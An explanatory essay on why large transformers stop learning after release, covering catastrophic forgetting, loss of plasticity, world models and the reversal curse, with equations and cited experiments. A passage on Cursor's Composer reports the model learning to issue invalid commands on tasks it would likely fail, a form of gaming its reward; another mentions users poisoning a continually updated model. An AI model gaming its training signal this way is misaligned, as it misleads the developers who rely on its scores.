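# Continual learning and grounded world models in large transformers, and whether general AI needs them

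## How a transformer learns and why it stops

Large language models are neural networks that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. Nearly all the well-known ones, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, use the transformer, a design from 2017. A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine what output it gives for each input. Developers train the model for weeks or months, mostly on text, and then release it with its weights fixed, so using it does not change it.

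Many researchers see two shortcomings in large transformers. The models stop learning when they are released, and most of what they learned in training came from descriptions of the world, with little or no contact with the world itself. How serious each shortcoming is depends partly on how transformers work.

### From text to prediction

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. *Karpathy's MicroGPT* describes a 200-line teaching model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains on about 32,000 names and has a vocabulary of only 27 tokens, the letters a to z plus a start marker. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens and about 375 billion weights. It is a good model to study because the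 team published its training logs along with the weights.

The network first swaps each token for its embedding, a list of numbers (6,144 of them in the large K2-Horizon model) that training has set. A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so "bank" starts out identical in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. Attention is the step that brings in the context. The network multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores a token's query against the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. For a whole sequence X this is

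Attention(X) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V, where Q = XW_q, K = XW_k and V = XW_v.

Here d is the length of a key, and the softmax function turns scores into shares. A second, smaller network then processes each token's vector separately. The large K2-Horizon model has 61 such layers, and the last one produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Training compares those probabilities with the token that really came next. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. After "emm", the correct next letter in Karpathy's list might be "a": a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1. Calculus then supplies the gradient ∇L, which lists for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The update moves each weight a small step the other way:

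θ ← θ − η∇L

θ stands for all the weights and η, the learning rate, for the size of the step. A weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.48. Real training uses refinements of this rule, but the principle is the same. For its largest model the K2 Team made 450,000 updates, each on a batch of about 34 million tokens, for a total of 15.1 trillion. By the end the loss averaged 0.98, which corresponds to a typical probability of roughly 38 percent on the correct token.

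Training on a batch of text about tax law changes many of the same weights the network uses for chemistry and French, because nothing in the training procedure gives a fact its own place in the network.

### The stages of training

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge and varied body of text, and it gains most of its knowledge this way. Many developers now add a middle stage with longer and more carefully chosen documents. In K2-Horizon, this stage used another 1.9 trillion tokens.

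Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and trains the model further on new data. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same loss function but uses example conversations in which an assistant answers well. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes this stage as small and gives an example of 0.6 billion tokens, against 4 trillion in pretraining. That is no longer a safe generalisation, since the K2 Team used 330 billion tokens.

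Reinforcement learning does not require a correct next token. The model generates an answer or a series of actions, something scores the result, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a second model trained to imitate human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as running a program's tests.

The order of these training stages varies. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model that appears in *Represented but misread* (2026), did supervised fine-tuning first, then training on preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning. The K2 Team ran reinforcement learning on five copies of its largest model, each for a different area such as search or tool use, then merged their weights into one model and did supervised fine-tuning last. In both cases, the weights stop changing once the developers are satisfied with the test results.

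### What happens to a user's correction

Suppose ChatGPT suggests a steak recipe and the user replies, "I'm vegetarian." The reply is added to the model's input as tokens. Attention lets the model use these tokens in everything it generates afterwards, so the next recipe has no meat. This is in-context learning, in which a model uses information in its current input without changing its weights. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) describes this adaptation as happening "purely at inference time", meaning while the model is running. The software computes no loss or gradient with which to update the weights, so the correction works only while it stays in the input.

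A new conversation would start without this information if not for the harness, the software around the model that decides what goes into the input. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT has been able to save notes about a user since April 2024, at first mainly on request. In 2025, OpenAI added a background process that compiles notes from past chats. The 2026 version also revises them over time, so a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore changes to the past tense after the trip. When the vegetarian user returns, the harness can put the relevant note into the input, and the model can use it through in-context learning. The note is an external memory, a record separate from the chat, and OpenAI warns that deleting the chat does not necessarily delete it. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, details from past chats can be lost unless the user explicitly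 saves them.

The model's weights, meanwhile, do not change. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, notes that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change them either. Chats can slowly influence later models through training. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user's settings allow it. The remark about being vegetarian could then end up in a later model's training data, but as one line among trillions of tokens, it would do next to nothing for the person who wrote it.

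### Why developers freeze the weights

Cost is the obvious reason companies serve one model to everybody instead of training a copy for each user. The final weights of the large K2-Horizon model fill 758 gigabytes, so private copies for 100 million users would take about 76 exabytes (76 billion gigabytes), and training needs much more memory than storage does. Small sets of add-on weights would reduce the cost, but *What are the real problems of continual learning?* still lists the expense and technical difficulty of updating a model often, or differently for different users, among the practical obstacles.

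If all users share one model, a correction from one of them would change everyone's answers. A model that learned "I'm vegetarian" from one user would be wrong about most others. Some users would also lie. The article in Transformer predicts that bad actors could easily make a model racist if it updated on all feedback, and that well-meaning users could undo some of its earlier training. The article offers no experimental evidence, but the worry is reasonable because the update rule cannot distinguish an honest correction from a malicious one.

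Quality control is another reason to stop training, which can go badly wrong without much warning. During the K2-Horizon run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the team went back to an older saved copy 40 times over the course of pretraining. Later training, at a lower learning rate, needed only three such restarts, so gentle updates are safer, but few companies would want even three while customers were using the model. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that updating weights during use brings back forgetting and instability. Test results also apply only to the weights that the developers tested. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in *Transformer*, pointed out that once a model keeps learning after release, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore".

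Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has gone a good way towards continually updating the weights of its deployed model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts users' reactions into scores, adjusts all the weights, runs a battery of tests and releases the updated model if it passes. In a comparison on live traffic, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

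The gains are modest. At first the team discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Broken commands therefore never received a bad score, and Composer began to learn to issue them on tasks it would probably fail. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* says that nobody yet ships true online weight updates from user data at scale. Given Cursor's work, this is true only if "online" means an update after each interaction. Composer is still one shared model whose weights stay fixed between releases.

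### What continual learning demands

Continual learning means improving through a sequence of experiences, which requires three things. The system must keep its old abilities, and losing them through new training is called catastrophic forgetting. It must also remain able to learn, and a decline in that ability is called loss of plasticity. Finally, what it learned earlier should make later things easier to learn, which is called transfer. For example, a mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster.

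*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) turns two of these into numbers. Let a model go through K stages of training, and let R(i, j) be its accuracy on the task of stage j after it has finished stage i, with i = 0 for the untouched model. Then

- backward transfer is the average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) over k = 1, …, K − 1;
- forward transfer is the average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k) over k = 2, …, K.

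Suppose a model trains on using software tools and then on finance questions. Its accuracy with tools is 80 percent after the first stage and 60 percent after the second, so backward transfer is −20 points, which is forgetting. Its accuracy on finance rises from 20 to 30 percent during the tool training, before it has seen any finance data, so forward transfer is +10 points. Neither number measures plasticity, which requires comparing R(k, k), the accuracy on task k just after training on it, with the accuracy a fresh network would reach.

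In this scheme, an "update" between stages may change the weights, rewrite the instructions in the input or add to an external memory, so ChatGPT's notes would count. The article in Transformer defines learning more narrowly, as a change of weights, and by that standard a model that only saves notes has not learned anything. Much of the disagreement over whether current systems learn continually comes from this difference in definition. The three demands are the better test because they apply wherever the new information is stored.

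### World models, found and built

The idea of a world model is older than modern AI. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces it to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds and use them to try out an action before taking it. In AI, a world model is an internal model that represents the state of an environment and predicts how it changes, including under actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out what such a model has to approximate:

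s(t+1) ~ p( · | s(t), a(t), e) and o(t) ~ p( · | s(t), e)

The next state s(t+1) depends on the present state, the action a(t) and the environment e, such as a particular kitchen. The observation o(t) usually shows only part of the state. If a mug stands behind a cereal box, it is part of the state even though it is hidden from the camera. A robot whose model no longer includes the mug will not predict that reaching behind the box may knock the mug over.

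People often use "world model" more loosely than this. *World Models* (2026), a survey, finds no universally accepted definition and notes that the label is even applied to video generators that don't model actions at all. Zhu also uses the term broadly, so that a learned representation of an environment's structure or state can be enough.

It matters whether a world model was built deliberately or found in a trained system. Designers build one by explicitly training a system to predict an environment, for instance the next camera image after a robot arm makes a given movement, so they know where the model is. A language model has no part trained this way. It is trained to predict the next token, and researchers have to examine its internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes for an input, to find out whether it also represents the state of the things its text describes.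 *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) draws a related distinction between explicit models, which simulate what happens next, and implicit models, whose knowledge of the world lies in the arrangement of their internal representations.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a test for world models found inside trained networks. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images. The network contains a world model if a simple function, typically a linear one, can read the robot's position on a floor plan from the network's internal numbers. The model counts as learned only if an equally simple function cannot read the position from the raw image, since otherwise the network has added nothing. Good predictions are not enough, because a program could predict every position in noughts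 and crosses from a lookup table without any model of the game. The test covers the state of the world and deliberately leaves out the effects of actions, so a network could pass it without representing how actions change the world, which a world model is also supposed to do. A video generator can have the opposite limitation, producing realistic footage without reliably keeping track of objects hidden from view.

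### The thesis

The thesis at issue is that large transformers, as developers now train and release them, cannot become general AI without continual learning after release and a world model grounded in perception and action. Grounding connects a symbol to what it is about through something other than more symbols. General AI here means a single system that can, by whatever means, carry out diverse tasks in many environments, including physical ones, and adapt to unfamiliar ones. This is close to what Zhu calls a generalist agent. The thesis could be right about continual learning and wrong about grounded world models, or the reverse.

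## Why new training damages old abilities and later learning

A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training it on one thing can change its answers about another. Those answers can get better or worse, and a short calculation shows which, and roughly by how much.

### How one update changes another answer

Let a be an example the model already handles and b a new one. A training step on b moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L_b. If the step is small, the loss on a changes by roughly its own gradient times that movement:

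L_a(θ − η∇L_b) − L_a(θ) ≈ −η ∇L_a · ∇L_b

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive, both examples change the weights in similar directions, and learning b also lowers the loss on a. If it is negative, the step that lowers the loss on b raises the loss on a, which is called interference. Enough interference amounts to catastrophic forgetting.

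A single linear unit with two inputs multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products. With weights (0.5, 0.5), it correctly outputs 1 for the input (1, 1). It is then trained to output 0 for the input (1, 0), for which it currently outputs 0.5. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is 0.5 for the first weight and zero for the second, since the second input is zero. One step at a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to (0, 0.5). The unit now correctly outputs 0 for (1, 0), but its output for (1, 1) has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

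The unit forgot even though it had the capacity to fit both examples. Weights of (0, 1) would have given both correct answers, but training on the new example did not increase the second weight.

The formula predicts no damage from this step because an example with zero loss also has a zero gradient. For the same reason, it can't predict damage to a well-learned answer until the first updates have changed that answer. But the formula is accurate only for small steps. At a learning rate of 0.5, the first step moves the weights to (0.25, 0.5) and the old answer to 0.75. The old example then has a gradient of (−0.25, −0.25) and the new one has (0.25, 0), so their dot product is −0.0625. For the next step, the formula predicts a rise of 0.031 in the old loss, and the true rise is 0.039.

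### What scale and pretraining changed

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen called this effect catastrophic interference in 1989. It counted against neural networks as models of the mind, since people learn most things in sequence. It also supported the theory that the hippocampus, the brain's store for recent episodes, records an experience at once, while the cortex learns it slowly, mixed with other experiences.

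For decades, researchers studied the problem mostly in small networks. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that this misled them. A modern language model is trained in several stages on very different data, which would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before.

There is good evidence that pretrained models forget less than models that start from random weights, and that larger pretrained models forget less still (reviewed in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, 2024). One proposed reason is that pretraining leaves the weights in a flat region, where moving them changes the loss very little. Another is that larger models represent different tasks in more nearly perpendicular directions, which brings the dot product in the formula close to zero.

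Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, measured the gradients directly. They trained models of 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text and inserted 100 examples of an artificial comparison task every 100 batches. They then measured how closely the gradients from ordinary text matched the direction that helped with the task (0 means unrelated, 1 means identical). In a model with 20 million weights, the similarity was 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. In a model with a billion weights, it was close to zero. Larger models therefore kept what they had learned until the task appeared again, while small ones had to relearn it almost from the beginning each time.

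A model can also forget because it runs out of storage space. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho et al., 2026) cites estimates that a transformer can hold 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. A small model that trains for long enough fills up and can then learn only by overwriting. In the paper, a model with 6 million weights that had trained on 17,000 tokens per weight lost some of its English whenever its Spanish improved. A model that had stopped at 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish with no loss of English, provided that training penalised changes in its old predictions. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 45 tokens per weight, so by this measure it should have plenty of room.

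But having room for new skills does not guarantee that a model keeps its old ones, as the linear unit showed. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that models of every size it tested could not reach high accuracy on science questions through supervised fine-tuning without losing a substantial part of their earlier abilities. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting across most abilities, although smaller models lost more of their skill at citing sources. These results are compatible with those of Marek and colleagues, who compared models with equal pretraining loss. Released models differ in many ways besides size, and fine-tuning on narrow data does not train them to use their spare room to protect old skills.

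Careful training can keep the losses small, even in very large models. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) retrained all the weights of Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion weights, mainly for work in law, tax and journalism. They say they almost completely eliminated forgetting. The model's average on general tests rose from 73.5 to 76.7, but its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9.

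### Whether forgotten skills are gone

A network that answers wrongly after new training may still hold the relevant knowledge. Researchers can check with a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen property from the network's internal representations. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), three image classifiers scored between 77 and 87 percent on a first task, but between 48 and 59 percent on the same task after training on a second. For two of them, a linear probe on the damaged network came within about a percentage point of the original accuracy. Most of the harm was in the final layers. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) likewise found almost no harm in the early layers, some of which became more useful for the first task.

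The same thing happens in language models. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned models on random labels to make them forget a skill, but probes could still read the right answers about as well as before.

More recent work separates fast forgetting from slow forgetting. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a shift that blocks access to all the old facts together. The shift depends on what the new facts have in common, and training never reverses it because it keeps helping with those facts. Each old fact also erodes slowly and separately. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes behaviour, which fine-tuning suppresses quickly, from representations, which drift slowly.

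Some of the loss is real. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), researchers realigned the representations of image classifiers with their original form. This restored most of the accuracy on the old task, but full accuracy returned for only one of the training methods. Probes can also overstate what a network has retained, because researchers train them on labelled examples of the old task. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) repeats a warning from van de Ven and colleagues that a successful probe does not by itself show that meaningful knowledge remains. A skill that only a probe can find is of no use to the network's users, though it may be much easier to restore than to teach again.

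### Why protected updates still forget

The interference formula suggests removing any part of each update that would raise the loss on old examples. If v is the proposed update and h is the gradient of the old loss, the safe update is u = v − (h · v / |h|²) h whenever h · v is positive. Then h · u is zero, so according to the formula the old loss should not change.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, tested this on Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. They trained a small set of add-on weights to make the model label the sentiment of a text with arbitrary codes, then checked whether it still correctly answered 23 prompts it had got right before. In one set of experiments with two models, all 8,192 protected updates satisfied the constraint, but Mistral kept only about 4 percent of its old answers.

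Their analysis splits the change in the old loss over the whole of training into four parts:

L(θ_T) − L(θ_0) = Σ [ h · u + (∇L − ∇Q) · u + (∇Q − h) · u + r ]

L is the loss on all the old behaviour, and Q is the loss on the sample of old examples used for protection. The vector h is a gradient of Q that the software may have saved several steps ago. The constraint controls only the first term, h · u. The second term comes from the mismatch between the sample and all the old behaviour, the third grows as the saved gradient goes out of date, and r comes from taking steps of finite size. In the linear unit above, the old gradient was exactly zero, so the constraint had nothing to remove, and all the damage from the first step came through r.

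The result also depended on where the team applied the constraint. Training used Adam, a common refinement of the basic update rule that rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. A single constraint on the gradient before Adam left 97.8 percent of the old answers intact at the end, while the same constraint on the finished update left 7.1 percent. This is surprising, since the finished update is what moves the weights. Constraining the gradient before Adam was also less reliable than its final score suggests. Its score fell to 30 percent after 16 updates before recovering, and on a stricter test with other old prompts it finished at 55 percent. Mixing old examples into the training did as well on the 23 prompts and better on the stricter test, at 74 percent.

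Training with no protection kept under 4 percent on the stricter test. But when Ma and colleagues taught sentiment with ordinary words instead of codes, the same training kept 99 percent on that test, though only 48 percent of the original 23 answers. Only the form of the answer had changed, so the unfamiliar codes probably caused much of the damage in the first case.

### Loss of plasticity

Earlier training can also interfere with later learning, even in a model that remembers everything. Measuring this loss of plasticity requires tasks that stay equally hard, so that a falling score reflects a decline in the model's ability to learn.

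Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, built such a sequence from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The network trained on 1,200 images, was tested on 200 others, and then moved on to a new pair of objects. Its accuracy reached up to 88 percent on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear model, or worse, at every learning rate the team showed.

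In a second experiment, an image classifier received five new categories at a time, up to 100. At first it was more accurate than a network retrained from scratch on the same categories, but by the end it was 5 percent less accurate. Forgetting could not explain the decline, because the classifier kept training on the old categories too. The effect was worse in reinforcement learning. Although the ground stayed the same, a simulated ant improved its walking for about 3 million time steps and then got worse, and after 20 million it failed every time.

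In the failing networks, the weights had grown, many units had come to output zero for every input, and the remaining units increasingly duplicated one another. A unit that always outputs zero passes back no gradient, so ordinary training cannot make it active again. In one test on scrambled images of digits, up to a quarter of the units were in this state after 800 tasks.

The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces the least useful units while training goes on. At each step the algorithm updates a usefulness score for every unit:

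usefulness ← 0.99 × usefulness + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

A unit scores low if it rarely produces much output or if later units barely use what it produces. Every so often the algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The reset unit can learn again but has no immediate effect on the network's answers. Its score also starts at zero, so the algorithm doesn't replace it again for a set number of updates. In a layer of 512 units, the algorithm replaces only about one unit every 200 updates. On the growing set of categories, this method completely removed the loss of plasticity.

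### How far the problem reaches language models

Those networks were small and mostly classified images. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that two techniques commonly used in language models can greatly reduce the problem. Normalisation keeps the signals inside a network to a standard scale, and weight decay steadily shrinks the weights. Dohare and colleagues agree that shrinking the weights helps, but found that normalisation eventually made the problem worse. However, they tested a form related to batch normalisation, while transformers generally use layer normalisation.

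Another reply is that experimenters change the task too suddenly. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a network on images of digits with random labels and replaced the labels for each new task. After 50 abrupt changes, its training accuracy had fallen from 100 percent to chance. When they blended the old labels into the new ones in steps of 2 percent, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. They argue that a small change moves the best weights only slightly, so training can follow them, while a sudden change can leave the network stuck in a poor solution.

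*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested these replies on transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, using both layer normalisation and weight decay. The models trained repeatedly on a cycle of eight languages, with 5 billion tokens of one language before moving to the next. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded it. Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. Three of the smaller models also slowed when trained on all eight languages mixed together from the start, so abrupt switches between languages cannot be the whole cause.

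Larger models held out longer. With P as the number of weights, not counting the embeddings, the decline began after about

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens. For a billion weights this gives 1.8 trillion tokens, which fits earlier reports that models of that size become harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion. For 375 billion weights, the size of the large K2-Horizon model, it would give roughly 240 trillion tokens, about 14 times what that model trained on. This stretches the formula more than a thousandfold beyond the largest model tested, so it is a rough guess at best. If it is anywhere near right, though, loss of plasticity is no obstacle to training a large model once, and would matter mainly for a system meant to keep learning for years.

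Harwani and Zheng's *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) found harm much earlier in training. Models with 100 million to a billion weights that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish were worse at English than models trained on English throughout. The second group's extra English may explain part of the gap, although Harwani and Zheng say that half the training was largely enough for the models to level off. In their small image networks, the gap almost vanished as the networks got larger. It persisted in the language models, where the amount of training data increased with model size.

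### One interaction behind transfer, forgetting and lost plasticity

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, trace all these effects to the interaction between single tokens. They ask how training on one token u changes the log-probability of another token o:

Δ(o, u) ≈ η ∇log π(o) · ∇log π(u)

Here π is the probability the model gives to the token in its context. This is the interference formula with the sign reversed, because a higher log-probability means a lower loss. Their contribution is to break the dot product into parts. A training example raises the score of the correct token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. These changes can affect another prediction directly if both predictions involve the same tokens. They can also spread through the readout, the final matrix that turns the network's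 internal vector into scores, because related tokens share directions there.

When Δ is positive, learning transfers, and its size can help in choosing training data. Ren and colleagues used it to pick the most helpful 5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights solved 63.6 percent of test problems after training on that selection, compared with 61.0 percent after training on a random 5 percent. The gain is small, but computing Δ requires no gradients.

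Negative values cause forgetting in one of two ways. In a collision, a few updates strongly contradict the model's confident predictions. The team measures the force of an update by its energy, E = 1 − 2p + Σπ², where p is the probability the model gives the correct token and Σπ² is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 and "Lyon" 0.005, but the training text has "Lyon". Then E is about 1.97, close to the maximum of 2. Skipping updates with an energy above 1.5 protected general abilities and lowered the score on the new mathematics task by at most 2.6 points. Skipping all updates above 1.0 badly hurt the new learning. The team found that extreme updates are common when a model trains on other people's text and rare when it trains on its own output. This may be why reinforcement learning tends to cause less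 forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

Erosion happens when many weak conflicts add up. Worked solutions in mathematics often begin with phrases like "To solve this". Training on each one slightly raises the chance that the model will begin any answer this way, until it starts giving long answers to multiple-choice questions that call for a single letter. Skipping extreme updates hardly helped, since no single update was extreme. Teaching the mathematics in a different response format from the old questions did help. This is consistent with the harm that the arbitrary codes did in the experiments of Ma and colleagues.

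Models lose plasticity through changes to the readout, because every learning signal must pass back through it to reach the layers below. Training on one subject reshapes the readout to suit that subject, which weakens the signals that reach those layers from other subjects. During training on about 100 million tokens of medical text, the share of the signal that got through held up for medicine but fell for mathematics, programming and general questions, and the model became slower to learn those three subjects. Restoring the original readout recovered part of the lost ability. This reset helped more when the signal had weakened more, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across models, tasks and stages of training.

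The approximation holds for one small step at a time. Ren and colleagues say the readout is only one source of lost plasticity. Restoring the old readout is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it, because the old readout lacks whatever the new one had learned.

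## What a model learns when it is trained on a new fact or concept

Whether a model has learned a new fact from training depends on the task used to test it. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*." The director and the film are invented, so no model could already know about them.

A model fine-tuned on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" may be able to supply the title when given the words before it. Answering "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" is a different task because the title now comes before the name. Drawing consequences from the fact is harder still. If a second training document reports that *A Journey Through Time* won the main prize at a festival in Lisbon, the model should be able to name Barrington as the director whose film won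 there, although this appears in neither document.

Next-token prediction directly rewards only repeating the training text. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuned models answered up to 80 percent of questions that resembled their training data. They answered none about new entities with uncommon names, and none that required advanced reasoning.

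*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested these abilities separately with invented events set between 2030 and 2035, such as typhoons and a football World Cup. Some questions were about a single fact, some required a chain of about three facts, and some were about likely consequences, such as an event's effect on the economy. After two standard kinds of fine-tuning on 542 facts, models answered only 12 percent of the questions correctly. When the facts were in their input instead, they answered 91 percent of the single-fact questions correctly, but only 33 percent of those about consequences. The models declined to answer 44 percent of the consequence questions, which explains much of that shortfall. All the models were open, with 4 to 8 billion weights, and much larger models may do better.

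### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on 30 facts that put the name first, like the Barrington sentence, and 30 others that put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. For the name-first facts, the model correctly answered 50 percent of questions that gave the name and none that gave the description. For the description-first facts, it scored 96.7 percent in the trained direction and 0.1 percent in reverse. When a question gave Barrington's film, her name was no more probable than a random name from the training data. The training data also included other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed, but this did not help.

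The loss function suggests why. For a sentence made up of a name N, some linking words R and a title T, the loss is

L = −log p(N) − log p(R | N) − log p(T | N, R)

Each term involves predicting text from what comes before it, so the update makes the title more probable after the name but doesn't train the model to predict the name from the title. By Bayes' rule, raising one of these probabilities should raise the other, all else being equal, but nothing in a transformer enforces this, because the network computes the two predictions from different inputs. In the interference formula, the gradients for the two directions seem to have a dot product near zero, so training on one hardly affects the other.

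*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this explanation by hiding words in the training sentences and making models fill them in. Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, correctly answered 45 percent of reversed questions about the invented celebrities when the hidden words sometimes included the name, and none when the name was never hidden.

Even the successful models seemed to store a fact and its reverse separately. Their internal representations of the two were far apart, and in Gemma a linear probe could not distinguish such a pair from a pair of unrelated facts. A more complicated link could still exist, but the models had most likely learned two separate facts rather than a single fact that can be stated in either direction.

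Changing the training data can also reduce the reversal curse, which is therefore a strong tendency of next-token training and not an absolute limit. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, which doubles the number of tokens. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used specially designed training data to raise a billion-weight model's success on reversals from near zero to 50 percent.

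GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, also showed this asymmetry. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold personal information, but Llama-1 models without any such training showed the same asymmetry.

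### The same facts in the input and in the weights

A model can easily identify the film's director if the Barrington sentence is in its input. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) studied this difference systematically in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on a set of documents or put the same documents in its input. For the largest sets, they put only a random eighth of the documents in the input because very long inputs made the model less accurate. They then checked to which of several possible answers the model assigned the highest probability.

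| Training material | Test | Documents in the input | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 examples about invented celebrities | Reversals | Almost perfect | Near zero, where guessing gives 25 percent |
| 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated 10 times | Reversals | Better than fine-tuning, by a smaller margin | Weaker |
| 69 pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Conclusions that follow | Much better than fine-tuning | Above chance |
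| 2,200 short articles about 110 made-up categories | Reversals and deductions | Moderately better than fine-tuning | Above chance on reversals |

The score near zero is worse than guessing because the fine-tuned model had learned which names tend to come last. It favored names that had come after a description during training, whatever the question.

Fine-tuning sometimes worked better than putting documents in the model's input. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model, drew some kinds of conclusion better after fine-tuning. Facts were also easier to reverse when they belonged to a larger body of knowledge. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may work out that eagles are birds if other documents mention that eagles have wings. In a test of an invented mathematical procedure, the fine-tuned model improved steadily with more training examples, while adding examples to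 the input made little difference.

Combining the two methods produced the biggest improvement. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the documents and write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, then added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set often worked better than putting the documents in the input. The information was already in the original documents, but ordinary fine-tuning had not made it usable.

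The team tested only Gemini models, and mostly with nonsense words, which seem to impair in-context learning. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the model became much worse at reversing facts in its input. The advantage of in-context learning may therefore be larger with realistic material. But according to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, there is no universal method for carrying what a model learns in context beyond that context.

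### Side effects of new facts

Training on unfamiliar facts can make a model less accurate about familiar ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions about real facts. They counted a fact as unknown if the original model had never given the right answer in 170 attempts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them it gave more false answers to other questions, which is known as hallucination. A simple equation fitted the results well:

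accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the examples are unknown and the model has learned only the known half, the equation gives a test accuracy of 40.6 percent. This accuracy falls to 36.4 percent once the model has learned the unknown half too.

Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts. In the most extreme case, where the researchers trained it only on unknown facts, the model stopped early still correctly answered 96 percent of the questions it had reliably got right before. After 50 passes through the data, it correctly answered 56 percent. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on known facts similarly peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as the model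 learned new ones. Accuracy did not fall like this when the researchers left out the new facts, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause.

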